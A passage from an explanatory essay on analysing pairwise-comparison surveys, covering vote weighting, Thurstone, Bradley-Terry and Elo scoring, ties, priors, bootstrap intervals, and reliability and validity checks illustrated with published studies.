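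On a public website, people should be free to stop when they like. Salganik and Levy calculate that accepting exactly ten responses per person, and discarding everyone who gave fewer, would have lost them about 75% of the responses in both the New York and OECD surveys. In a paid survey, the organiser can set the number of comparisons per person, using a trial to see when answers become faster and less consistent. The essay researchers excluded one judge who averaged one second per comparison and often disagreed with the others.

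Letting people answer as much as they like gives heavy voters more influence. In the simple score used on the All Our Ideas website, someone who votes 100 times counts 100 times as much as someone who votes once. Salganik and Levy illustrate this with an imaginary city where vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more. Suppose 10 vegans vote 100 times each and 90 other people vote 5 times each. The vegans are 10% of the respondents but cast 69% of the votes, so "more bike racks" would win about 69% of its comparisons.

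One solution is to divide each vote's weight by the number of votes that person cast. The bike racks' win share then falls to about 10%, but the 1,450 votes give only as much precision as about 550 equally weighted ones. A compromise is to count at most 20 votes per person, which reduces the vegans' share of the votes to 31%. If the top of the ranking changes when the organiser applies a limit, a few enthusiasts were probably deciding the result.

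Salganik and Levy's full model gives every respondent equal weight in the final score, but this solves only part of the problem. In both surveys, the average respondent hadn't seen about 90% of the ideas. The model fills those gaps using other people's votes, and vegans would be overrepresented among those people, so it would overestimate how much non-vegans like bike racks.

All these corrections depend on knowing which votes came from the same person. All Our Ideas has no login and starts a new session after ten minutes of inactivity, so one person can count as several. In the New York data, a website error also split 52 sessions into 710, and Salganik and Levy had to merge them before the analysis. A login would make such mistakes less likely, but they decided against one because it might discourage some kinds of people more than others.

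## Turning choices into scores with Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Elo

In the three-option survey described earlier, A beat B by 36 votes to 24, B beat C by 40 to 20, and A beat C by 45 to 15. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models use all 180 votes at once. Elo updates ratings after every vote, and earlier votes affect each update only through the current ratings.

### Thurstone: values that vary normally

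In the Thurstone model, the momentary value of option i is a random draw from a bell curve, or normal distribution, with mean S_i and standard deviation σ_i, and the higher draw wins. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, so

P(i beats j) = Φ((S_i − S_j) / σ_ij), with σ_ij² = σ_i² + σ_j² − 2r_ij σ_i σ_j

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and r_ij is the correlation between the two values. Working backwards from a vote share gives Thurstone's general law, S_i − S_j = z_ij σ_ij, where z_ij is the normal quantile of the share of votes that i won against j. The quantile is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.96 for 97.5%.

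The general law has too many unknowns to be usable. Each pair supplies one vote share but has its own unknown correlation, and each option also has an unknown mean and standard deviation. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that all the standard deviations are equal and all the correlations are zero. This makes σ_ij the same for every pair, so it can serve as the unit of the scale, and the law simplifies to S_i − S_j = z_ij.

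The table shows the quantiles for the example. Averaging each row, with a zero for the option against itself, gives the scores whose differences fit the quantiles with the smallest total squared error.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| B | −0.25 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.67 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.37 |

These scores imply that A wins 59.9% of its votes against B and 75.1% against C, and that B wins 66.5% against C. The real shares were 60%, 75% and 66.7%.

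Case V can mislead when one option divides people more than the others. Suppose two options have means 1 apart. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the better one wins 76% of the time. If one has a standard deviation of 3 instead, the better one wins only 62% of the time, and an organiser using Case V would estimate the gap at less than half its real size. In the crime survey, Thurstone avoided this by estimating a separate spread for each offence.

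Averaging quantiles gives a pair with five votes as much weight as a pair with 500, and it needs a result for every pair. It also fails if the vote on any pair is unanimous, because the quantile of 100% is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, point out that dropping unanimous pairs throws away valid votes and that capping their distance biases the scores. They recommend maximum likelihood instead. For any set of scores, the software calculates how probable the actual votes would have been, and it searches for the scores that make them most probable. Pairs with more votes then count for more, and some pairs can be missing as long as the comparison graph is connected.

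### Bradley-Terry: odds that multiply

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A beat B by 36 to 24, or 1.5 to 1, and B beat C by 2 to 1, so A should beat C by 1.5 × 2 = 3 to 1. A did beat C by that ratio, 45 to 15.

When odds multiply in this way, we can give C a strength of 1 and every other option a strength equal to its odds against C. The odds of i beating j are then p_i to p_j, which means that

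P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

In the example, strengths of 3, 2 and 1 exactly reproduce all three results (3/5, 3/4 and 2/3). Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 6, 4 and 2 would give the same results.

Real votes rarely fit so neatly, and the software again has to find the strengths that make them most probable. The likelihood is the product, over every pair in both directions, of

(p_i / (p_i + p_j))^w_ij

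where w_ij is the number of times i beat j. The 180 votes in the example are about 256,000 times as probable under strengths of 3, 2 and 1 as under equal strengths.

At the best-fitting strengths, the number of wins that the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually won. Zermelo rearranged this condition into a rule for improving a guess:

new p_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (p_i + p_j)]

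W_i is the total number of wins for option i, and n_ij is the number of votes comparing options i and j. If every option starts with a strength of 1, A's new strength is 81 / (60/2 + 60/2) = 1.35. Repeating the calculation for all three options brings the ratios of their strengths close to 3:2:1 within a few rounds.

| Round | A | B | C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
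| 1 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 2.31 : 1.83 : 1 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 2.79 : 2.01 : 1 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 2.92 : 2.02 : 1 |

Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* to rank proposals for experiments at a neutron source, after an AI model had compared every pair. They stopped when no strength changed by more than one part in 100 million, or after 10,000 rounds.

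Zermelo's rule always reaches the best strengths if finite ones exist, but it can be slow, as *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, groups the same terms differently:

new p_i = Σ_j [w_ij p_j / (p_i + p_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (p_i + p_j)]

Newman's rule gives the same strengths as Zermelo's in fewer rounds. With 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's rule took 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's took 12. Newman also tried both on a 2010 *Washington Post* survey, run on All Our Ideas, in which readers chose 76,632 times which of two political figures had had the worse week. Zermelo's rule took 54 rounds on that data and Newman's took 8.

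The lopsided version of the survey gives the same strengths because A still beats B by 1.5 to 1 and B still beats C by 2 to 1.

Many surveys report Bradley-Terry results on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. An option with strength p scores 400 × log₁₀(p) plus any constant, as long as it is the same for every option. A leads B by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), about 70 points, and C by 400 × log₁₀(3), about 191. The constant in the table is chosen to make the average score 1500.

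| Option | Win share | Thurstone score | Bradley-Terry strength | Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.5% | 0.31 | 3 | 1587 |
| B | 53.3% | 0.06 | 2 | 1517 |
| C | 29.2% | −0.37 | 1 | 1396 |

### Why the two models rarely disagree on the order

Taking the natural logarithm of each strength puts the Bradley-Terry model in the same form as Thurstone's. The chance of winning again depends on the gap d between two scores, but the logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^−d) replaces the normal curve Φ(d). The two curves have almost the same S shape. If we stretch one by a factor of about 1.7, they never differ by more than about one percentage point. In the example, multiplying the Thurstone gaps by 1.62 gives the Bradley-Terry gaps almost exactly. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the choice between the models a matter of preference.

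The curves differ most, in relative terms, when one option almost always wins. At a gap where the normal curve predicts one upset in 1,000 votes, the stretched logistic curve predicts about five. This difference can change the ranking if votes are lopsided and some pairs are missing. Suppose A wins 90% of its votes against B, B wins 90% against C, D wins 99% against C, and nobody compares the other pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, A is 9 × 9 = 81 times as strong as C, and D is 99 times as strong as C, so D comes first. Under Thurstone, A is 2.56 above C and D is 2.33 above C, so A comes first. Collecting votes on A against D would settle their order better than arguing about which curve is right.

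### Elo: one step per vote

An Elo calculation starts every option at the same rating, such as 1500. Before each vote, it works out the expected score of option A against option B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry probability written on the Elo scale. After the vote, the rating becomes

new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K, or K-factor, sets how far one result can move a rating. With K = 32, an option that leads by 400 points gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat.

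Elo is an online approximation of the Bradley-Terry fit, processing votes one at a time as they arrive. The change in R_A that most quickly raises the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the latest vote is proportional to S_A − E_A, so each Elo update is a small step in that direction. A joint fit keeps going back over all the votes until no adjustment improves the result, while Elo uses each vote only once.

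The order of the votes then matters. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1516 and 1484. B's win is then a slight upset, so B gains about 17.5 points and finishes on about 1501.5, with A on 1498.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same margin. Fitting the model to both votes at once would give A and B the same score.

The effect is larger in a longer survey because the ratings never settle when K is constant. If a survey has only A and B, and A wins 60% of the time, A should lead by 70 points. By a rough calculation, with K = 32 the gap keeps fluctuating by about 76 points either side of that, so B would be ahead nearly one time in five. With K = 4, the fluctuation falls to about 26 points, but if the ratings start equal, the gap would average only about 35 points after 60 votes.

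### How order and the K-factor affect the ranking

In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues measured these effects for language models. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models, shuffled them into different random orders, and calculated Elo ratings for each order with K-factors from 1 to 64. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time, but when its true chance of winning was close to 50%, a single order often put the worse model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging over 100 random orders removed most of the instability, and averaging over more made little further difference.

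They also simulated three models with one pair missing. A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1, the average over 100 orders wrongly put C ahead of B, by 1361 to 1343. With K = 16, B was correctly ahead, by 1341 to 1333. C probably came out ahead with K = 1 because all three started at 1400 and A's wins quickly lowered B's rating, while C's rating could fall only through its results against B. Shuffling can't correct this, because the ratings change too slowly in every order.

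Boubdir and colleagues found the same pattern in people's judgements of real models' answers to 400 prompts. The settings hardly affected the ratings of two models with a 64% to 36% split, but did affect them when the split was 51% to 49%. The researchers recommend at least 100 random orders, a small K for close contests, and a larger K when one model is clearly better.

Some of this instability comes from chance rather than Elo. A model with a true 51% chance of winning each vote will lose the majority of 1,000 votes about one time in four, and a 51% to 49% split over 400 prompts could easily arise by chance. Averaging over many vote orders makes the rating reflect the collected votes more accurately, but it can't show which model would win with more votes.

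### When to use a running rating and when to fit all votes together

A running rating like Elo suits players whose strength changes, because older results gradually lose influence. A chess player's results from ten years ago are a poor guide to their strength today. If two evenly matched players keep playing each other with K = 32, each new game reduces the influence of earlier games on their rating gap by about 9%. After 25 more games, less than a tenth of that influence is left.

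For a fixed list of ideas, giving older votes less weight wastes information. The first vote on "ban fracking in the city's watershed" is as informative as the last, so the organiser should fit all the votes together. If opinion may have changed during a long survey, fitting each month separately will show any shift more clearly than a running rating. An organiser who has only Elo software can average the ratings over many random orders of the votes, as the researchers in the veterinary survey did with 500, but a joint fit makes this unnecessary.

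*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain on people's votes about language models. Glicko is a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is and adjusts uncertain ratings faster. The Markov chain ranks options by how often an imaginary walker visits them if it usually moves to the winner of a randomly chosen comparison.

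They used 244,978 comparisons of 57 models from Arena, where some models had over 30 times as many comparisons as others. They also used 2,858 comparisons of 11 models from SLAM, a tool that spreads comparisons evenly. The first two columns of results show how often each method kept the order i, j, k when a majority preferred i to j and j to k. The last two show how well it predicted the number of wins in a held-out quarter of the data, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

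| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of comparisons and Bradley-Terry for other datasets. They advise against Elo, despite its good predictions on Arena, because its results depended heavily on K.

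The differences on SLAM are small. Eleven models make only 165 sets of three, so Bradley-Terry's lead there amounts to a handful of sets. Its low prediction score on Arena is puzzling. Daynauth and colleagues attribute it to Bradley-Terry overestimating options that win very often, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each option's total wins in the votes it uses, and with so many votes it should also come close to the total in the remaining quarter. The low score may come from how they ran the fit. They are right that a new model can rank too high after a few lucky wins, but an organiser can deal with this by adding a prior and reporting uncertainty.

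Daynauth and colleagues also dispute that shuffling makes Elo reliable. Between two runs of 10,000 random orders each, with K = 25, two models swapped places and the ratings moved by more than ten points. These differences are hard to explain if the ratings were averages, since averages over 10,000 orders should agree to within a point or two.

### Ties

The simplest way to handle "about equal" answers is to count each one as half a win for both options, as Ding and colleagues did. A model published by Davidson in 1970, which Newman also fits, gives ties a probability of their own:

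P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j + 2ν√(p_i p_j))

P(tie) = 2ν√(p_i p_j) / (p_i + p_j + 2ν√(p_i p_j))

The software estimates ν, the odds of a tie between two equally strong options, along with the options' strengths. Ties become less likely as the difference in strength grows.

In the earlier example with 20 votes for A, 10 for B and 30 ties, counting each tie as half a win makes A 1.4 times as strong as B. In Davidson's model, A is twice as strong and ν is about 1.06. Ignoring the ties would give the same strengths for this single pair. In a longer list, ν is the same for every pair, so many ties on one pair are evidence that its two options are close.

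Half-wins therefore make gaps look smaller. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, allowing ties and splitting them made the scores more stable but the gaps too small, and this bias outweighed the gain in stability. Their software can't model ties, so they advise its users not to offer a tie button. The smaller gaps matter less to an organiser who needs only the order. According to the documentation of BradleyTerry2, a widely used software package, half-wins give similar results to more elaborate models in its examples once the scores are rescaled. *Resorting Media Ratings*, which describes a program for ranking films and series by pairwise choices, quotes this advice and follows it.

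### Options that win or lose every comparison

The film-ranking program's output is an example of options having no finite best score. After three answers, and some comparisons inferred from the user's old ratings, the program gave 23 anime series scores from −21 to 23 in log-odds. A gap of 20 means odds of almost 500 million to one. The standard errors were around 18,000 for most series, a sign that the answers put no upper limit on the gaps.

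A prior is an assumption about which scores are plausible before any votes come in. Like the penalties described earlier, it keeps the scores finite. Newman assumes that an option's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This has the same effect as giving every option two imaginary comparisons with an average option, one won and one lost. An option that won five out of five against average opponents then counts as having won six out of seven, which gives it an 86% chance of beating an average option. After 20 wins out of 20, the chance is 95%. The prior hardly affects options with many votes. In the three-option survey, it reduces A's strength relative to C from 3 to about 2.96.

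A prior can also reduce bias in small surveys, even when no option wins every comparison. With few respondents, some pairs will be unanimous by chance, which pushes the options' scores too far apart. In simulations, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that leaving out the unanimous pairs made the gaps too small instead. Their prior on the distance between two options, based on the distances implied by the other votes, removed much of the bias. An earlier prior, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, gave narrower intervals in their test but much larger errors, so narrow intervals alone are not evidence that a prior is good.

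### How uncertain the scores are

Every score needs an interval that shows how far it might have moved with different respondents. The most practical way to get one is a bootstrap:

1. Draw respondents at random from the survey until there are as many as before, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the votes of each person drawn, and fit the model again.
3. Repeat this at least 500 times.
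4. For each option, take the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores.

Each sample should draw respondents rather than single votes. Suppose the 36 to 24 result for A over B came from 15 people who each voted four times and never changed their minds. The evidence is then nine people against six. Drawing single votes would treat it as 60 independent opinions and make the interval for that result half as wide as it should be. Some redrawn samples will contain options that won or lost every comparison, so each fit should include the prior.

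If all 180 votes in the example came from different people, the 95% interval would be about −5 to 146 Elo points for A's lead over B and about 111 to 271 for A's lead over C. The survey therefore shows that A is better than C but leaves some doubt about whether A is better than B.

These intervals are for the gap between two options, which the organiser needs to decide which is better. Checking whether the intervals for each option's score overlap can give the wrong answer, because scores in a connected survey move together. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give an example in which the variances of two scores are 0.431 and 0.683 and their covariance, a measure of how much they move together, is 0.486. The variance of the gap is 0.431 + 0.683 − 2 × 0.486 = 0.142, so its standard error is 0.38. Treating the scores as independent would give 1.06, nearly three times as much. With a bootstrap, the organiser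 can simply record the gap in every round.

The intervals are estimates too. In Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulations, they had the right width on average, but with few respondents a particular interval could easily be too wide or too narrow. The intervals also account only for chance differences in who took part, not for errors caused by an ambiguous question or a wrong model.

### Checking whether the model fits

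Even the best-fitting scores may describe the votes badly. The organiser can check the fit by comparing the predicted result of each pair with the actual one.

If A and C had tied 30 to 30 in the example and the other two results had stayed the same, the best Bradley-Terry fit would be a compromise among the three results.

| Pair | Actual votes for the first option | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
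| A against B | 36 | 30.7 |
| B against C | 40 | 34.7 |
| A against C | 30 | 35.3 |

Every prediction is off by 5.3 votes. To judge whether this could be chance, we square each error, divide it by n × P × (1 − P), where n is the number of votes on the pair and P is the predicted share, and add up the results. The total is 5.8. If the model were correct, the total would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of compared pairs minus the number of options plus one. Here that is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and a total at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time. The test assumes independent votes, so repeated votes from the same people can make a good model fail the test.

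The test doesn't work in a long list where most pairs have one vote or none. The organiser can instead fit the model to, say, 90% of the respondents, predict the votes of the rest, and group those votes by predicted probability. If the model gave the favourite a 70% chance in 200 votes, the favourite should have won about 140 of them. If favourites win less often than predicted, this suggests that the scores are too far apart, which a stronger prior may correct.

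In a very large survey, even trivial misfits become statistically significant. Badly predicted pairs matter if they involve options near the cut-off, the rank above which the organiser selects options. The organiser should then look at the direct votes between those options as well as their scores.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk apply the same idea to respondents. They fit the model without one person, calculate how probable that person's answers are given the resulting scores, and examine anyone whose answers are unusually improbable. One of the 18 people in a video quality study stood out, but Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk kept this person's answers because they were much like everyone else's except on three of the options.

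### Letting the votes determine the curve

Poor predictions may mean that neither the normal nor the logistic curve describes how a gap in scores turns into wins. Upsets may be more common than either curve predicts, for example because some respondents click without reading. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve from the data. The method first fits ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. It then replaces the logistic curve with the curve that best matches the results, requiring only that a bigger lead in score never lowers an option's chance of winning and that the order of the two options doesn't matter. It can then refit the scores with the new curve and repeat the process.

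The new curve can be flat around zero, and the model then treats two options with slightly different scores as tied. This is sensible when there are too few votes to separate them. But too many rounds of refitting make the curve fit noise in the data, so Yamasaki chooses the number of rounds by testing predictions on results left out of the fit.

Yamasaki tried the method on simulated results with frequent upsets and on a season each of English football, American baseball and professional tennis. It improved the ranking in most cases, partly by declaring ties. In simulations with 25 matches per pair, the improvement was typically about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions for football and baseball improved only when few results were available for fitting. Predictions for tennis improved in more cases. Only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs among the 457 tennis players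 had met, which is closer to a survey with a long list of options, though none of the tests used survey answers.

A flexible curve still places every option on a single line, so it can't reproduce circular majorities or show that two groups of respondents want opposite things. Capturing those patterns requires a model that gives each respondent or group separate scores.

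## Testing whether the ranking would come out the same again

A ranking is reliable if repeating the survey with different people from the same population would give much the same order. It is valid if the order reflects what the organiser meant to measure. An organiser can test reliability with the votes already collected and some repeated questions, but testing validity usually requires evidence from outside the survey.

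### The veterinary survey

The survey of veterinary students and their workplace supervisors is a useful model because its researchers tested reliability in several ways. In an earlier study, students had rated 62 characteristics on a seven-point scale, and every theme was rated "important" or "very important". Those ratings don't help a school decide what to teach first, so *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training* used pairwise comparisons instead. The 91 characteristics came from group interviews that included students, recent graduates, supervisors and teaching staff, as Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues (2022) describe in *Stakeholder perspectives on veterinary student preparedness for workplace clinical training*.

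Staff at 26 veterinary schools passed the survey on to students and supervisors. In total, 901 people answered 50 random pairs each, which gave 45,050 choices. The median time was 14 minutes.

The researchers averaged each characteristic's Elo ratings over 500 random orders of the votes, then rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. Growth mindset characteristics had a median score of 0.67, and knowledge characteristics had a median of 0.38. The researchers see it as an advantage that the scores always fill the whole scale, whereas ratings that people give directly tend to bunch near the top. But rescaling would stretch any scores to fill the scale, even if the votes had been decided by coin toss, so the spread alone doesn't show that the characteristics differ.

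The table lists the reliability checks and the results that random answers would give.

| Check | Who answered | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when the pair is reversed | Six educators | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Three answers that form no circle | Six educators | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Same answer after eight weeks | Six educators | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Share giving the more common answer | Six educators | 0.76 | 0.66 |
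| Share giving the more common answer | Main survey | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between two halves | 134 respondents | 0.92 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau between two halves | 134 respondents | 0.75 | 0 |

The first two chance figures are medians from the researchers' simulations.

### Repeating questions to the same person

For the first three checks, six experienced educators from the research team answered 52 questions about 39 of the characteristics, arranged in 13 sets of three. For each set, they compared A with B, B with C, A with C, and then B with A. They repeated the whole test eight weeks later.

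Repeating pairs with the sides swapped reveals careless clicking, a habit of choosing one side, and indecision, though people who remember their first answer can look more consistent than they are.

Transitive triplets are a weaker test. The three choices in a triplet can combine in eight ways, and only two are circular, so random answers would pass about three times in four. Someone who always picks the longer phrase would pass every time. A low share of transitive triplets is a warning, but a high share, such as the educators' 0.97, mainly rules out random clicking.

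Repeating the same pairs after eight weeks is the hardest of the three tests because people have had time to forget their first answers. The educators gave the same answer 74% of the time, with individuals ranging from 65% to 85%. We would expect 74% if they had firm views on 48% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 52%. Some may also have changed their minds for good reasons, which a retest can't distinguish from wavering.

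The researchers report extremely small p-values for all these results, but they tested only whether the average of 5,000 simulated results was lower than the real one. With so many simulations, even a result barely above chance would pass. The real uncertainty comes from having just six people, all experts who had worked on the study, and students may be less consistent.

An organiser can avoid this problem by repeating a few pairs within the main survey and inviting a random sample of respondents back some weeks later. About 300 repeated answers, ideally each from a different person, would be enough to estimate a retest rate of 74% to within 5 percentage points.

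### Comparing different people's answers

The researchers measured agreement as the share of people who gave the more common answer to each pair, which averaged 76% in the educators' test and 74% in the main survey. They compared the educators' figure with a chance level of 51%, taken from a simulation of 5,000 people tossing coins. But the real pairs had only six answers each in the educators' test and about 11 in the main survey. With so few answers, one side usually leads by luck, and the more common result makes up 66% of six coin tosses on average and 62% of 11. So people agreed more than chance would produce, but by 10 to 12 percentage points rather than about 25.

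How often two people give the same answer to the same comparison is a better measure of agreement than the share who gave the more common answer. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, this rate would average 50%, however many people answered. If six people split four to two, the more common answer has a 67% share, but only seven of the 15 possible pairs of people agree.

The veterinary researchers also used an index that Clark and colleagues had proposed, which is the share of votes won by the option with the higher rating at the time. It was 67% for the veterinary votes, compared with 50% for random choices. A weighted version, in which big upsets count more, levelled off at about 0.75 once it included 75 people. The researchers took this as a sign that they had enough respondents for a stable ranking.

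The index averages over all the votes, so it can level off while individual options are still moving up or down. Levelling off is therefore not a reliable sign that the ranking has settled. The index would also level off, at about 0.5, if every vote were a coin toss. After 75 people, each characteristic had appeared about 82 times, so the standard error of its win share was still about 5.5 percentage points.

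### Splitting the respondents in half

In a split-half check of the ranking, the organiser randomly divides the respondents into two halves, calculates the options' scores separately for each half, and compares the results. The veterinary researchers did this with 134 people from one demographic group, 67 in each half. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92.

The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.75. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the halves agreed on 87.5% of the pairs and disagreed on 12.5%. With 91 characteristics, they disagreed on about 512 of the 4,095 pairs.

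Most of the reversed pairs will be close neighbours, but if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a characteristic still moves about eight places between the two rankings on average. The halves would agree well on which characteristics belong near the top, but not on which is ninth and which is fifteenth. For scores that follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.92 describes the same amount of agreement as a tau of about 0.74.

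Each half has only half the votes, so this check understates how reliable the full ranking is. The usual correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, turns a correlation of r between halves into 2r / (1 + r). For the veterinary survey this gives 0.96, the correlation we would expect between the ranking from all 134 people and a ranking from another 134 people. About one in 11 pairs of options would be ordered differently in the two rankings.

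Kinnear and colleagues calculated split-half correlations for 101 sets of pairwise judgements, mostly from education. The median was 0.79, with a range of 0.26 to 0.99. For each set, they divided the respondents in half 100 times and took the median correlation, which is safer than relying on a single split that may be lucky. The split has to be between people rather than votes, because if the same person's votes are in both halves, that person's peculiar tastes will look like agreement.

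Scale separation reliability, the formula that exam boards use, needs no splitting but tends to give higher figures, partly because it uses all the votes and partly because adaptive pairing inflates it. Its median across the same 101 sets was 0.91. The set with a split-half correlation of 0.26, which had only nine novice judges, had a scale separation reliability of 0.76, which many researchers would accept. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Reaching 0.8 usually takes about 20 appearances per item.

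More votes don't always make a ranking reliable. In three of the sets, people compared coffee, ice cream or pizza, and the scale separation reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each product had over 100 comparisons. Kinnear and colleagues suggest this is because people like different foods.

In the split-half test, both halves answered at the same time and were recruited through the same schools. A high correlation between them therefore suggests that another group recruited in the same way would produce a similar ranking, but not that schools that declined to take part would agree, or that students would give the same answers in five years.

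### Why the ranking is steadier than the choices

The educators changed about a quarter of their answers after eight weeks, yet two halves of a group of respondents produced similar rankings. Both can happen because mistakes and personal quirks partly cancel out when many people's answers are combined.

Suppose 60% of people choose A over B. Two people picked at random will give the same answer only 52% of the time. But in a random group of 101 people, A wins a majority about 98% of the time, so two such groups agree on the winner about 96% of the time. The full ranking is even more stable because each option's score depends on its results against many others.

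This works only if people's errors are independent. If a website showed the current leader next to each pair, an early lucky lead could attract more votes, and later voters would share the error. Salganik and Levy put voting and results on separate screens to reduce this risk. Respondents could still look at the results, but didn't see them while voting.

Errors that everyone shares don't cancel out. Suppose B is the right answer, but a misleading impression makes 60% of people choose A. The two groups of 101 will now agree on the wrong answer 96% of the time. Such a bias tends to raise every figure in the table of checks. If everyone favours impressive-sounding phrases, they will choose them when the pair is reversed and again after eight weeks, their choices will form no circles, and they will agree with one another.

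### When people agree on the wrong answer

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, measured a shared bias of this kind. They showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members were well informed. For each pair, participants chose the cause they thought more likely to kill a random person in the United States in the next year. The researchers took the right answers from official statistics.

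The answers were very reliable by the usual checks. The percentages of correct answers on the 106 pairs correlated at 0.93 between the two groups. The pairs included 18 sets of three, and the median person gave transitive answers to 17 of them. The majorities in both groups were transitive in all 18.

But strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, and only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. Most of the students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Surveying another thousand students would have made the order look more certain without correcting it.

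Students were right 71% of the time on average and League members 77%, and both groups could usually tell which cause killed more people if it killed at least twice as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people overestimated deaths from causes they often heard about or could easily remember or imagine. Warning people about these biases didn't help them correct their answers.

In a second experiment, students judged which of two words or occupations was more common and estimated how many times more common it was. The correlation between estimated and true ratios, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.90 for words and 0.81 for occupations, compared with 0.69 for causes of death. One likely reason is that people meet thousands of words a day but have little direct experience of death. A method that gives valid results on one subject can therefore give misleading results on another.

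### Testing validity

An organiser can test validity in three main ways:

- **Known groups.** People who cycle every day should rank "more bike racks" higher than people who never cycle. If they don't, something is wrong with the question or the options. Passing is weaker evidence, since a badly worded question could also separate the two groups.
- **A second method.** Ratings, interviews or a budget exercise should put the options in a similar order.
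- **Later behaviour or a known outcome.** If people choose between possible evening classes, the classes with high scores should attract more students when they open.

A second method can repeat the first one's errors. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 other students to estimate the number of deaths from each cause, the students again gave about equal numbers for accidents and for all diseases, although diseases killed 15 times as many people. Similarly, Clark and colleagues' scores for how strong men looked in photographs correlated at 0.96 or more with ratings of the same men, but at only about 0.44 with the men's measured grip strength.

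Adding more judges to that experiment did little to raise the correlation with grip strength, which was already 0.38 with only 14 of the 56 students. The students may have reached the limit of what anyone can tell from a photograph. Grip is also only one aspect of strength, and it correlated at just 0.46 with the men's body size.

*How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) compares pairwise scores with people's actual performance. The scores came from a study in which 43 mathematics PhD students each made 1,000 choices about which of two exam questions was harder to answer fully. After the study's organisers excluded eight hasty judges, the scale separation reliability was 0.88, and rankings from random halves of the judges correlated at 0.74.

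Benton looked at six papers from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper. The correlation between a question's judged difficulty and the average share of marks candidates lost on it ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. In most of the papers, the judgements were about as informative as the answers of one random candidate, and the answers of five candidates were almost always more informative. Predicting a question's average mark from its judged difficulty gave a typical error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 for guessing that every question was average.

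The reliability figures cover a wider range of questions than any one exam paper, which makes high correlations easier to reach. The judges may also have measured something slightly different from the candidates' results, because they judged how hard it was to get full marks, while the exam gave credit for partial answers. Some judges considered the number of steps and others the complexity of the idea. Doctoral students may also not notice what confuses a 16-year-old.

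In other surveys, the right comparison depends on how the organiser will use the ranking. If a city wants to know which ideas residents prefer, it is measuring their opinions, and no outside answer could prove them wrong. But if a veterinary school uses the ranking to redesign its course, it assumes that students and supervisors know what prepares someone for a placement. The school could test that assumption by measuring students on the 91 characteristics before their placements and checking whether the highly ranked ones best predict how well the students do. For votes on AI models' answers, the organiser can use questions with known answers and check whether people prefer the correct ones.

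## Finding disagreement and circular preferences that one ranking hides

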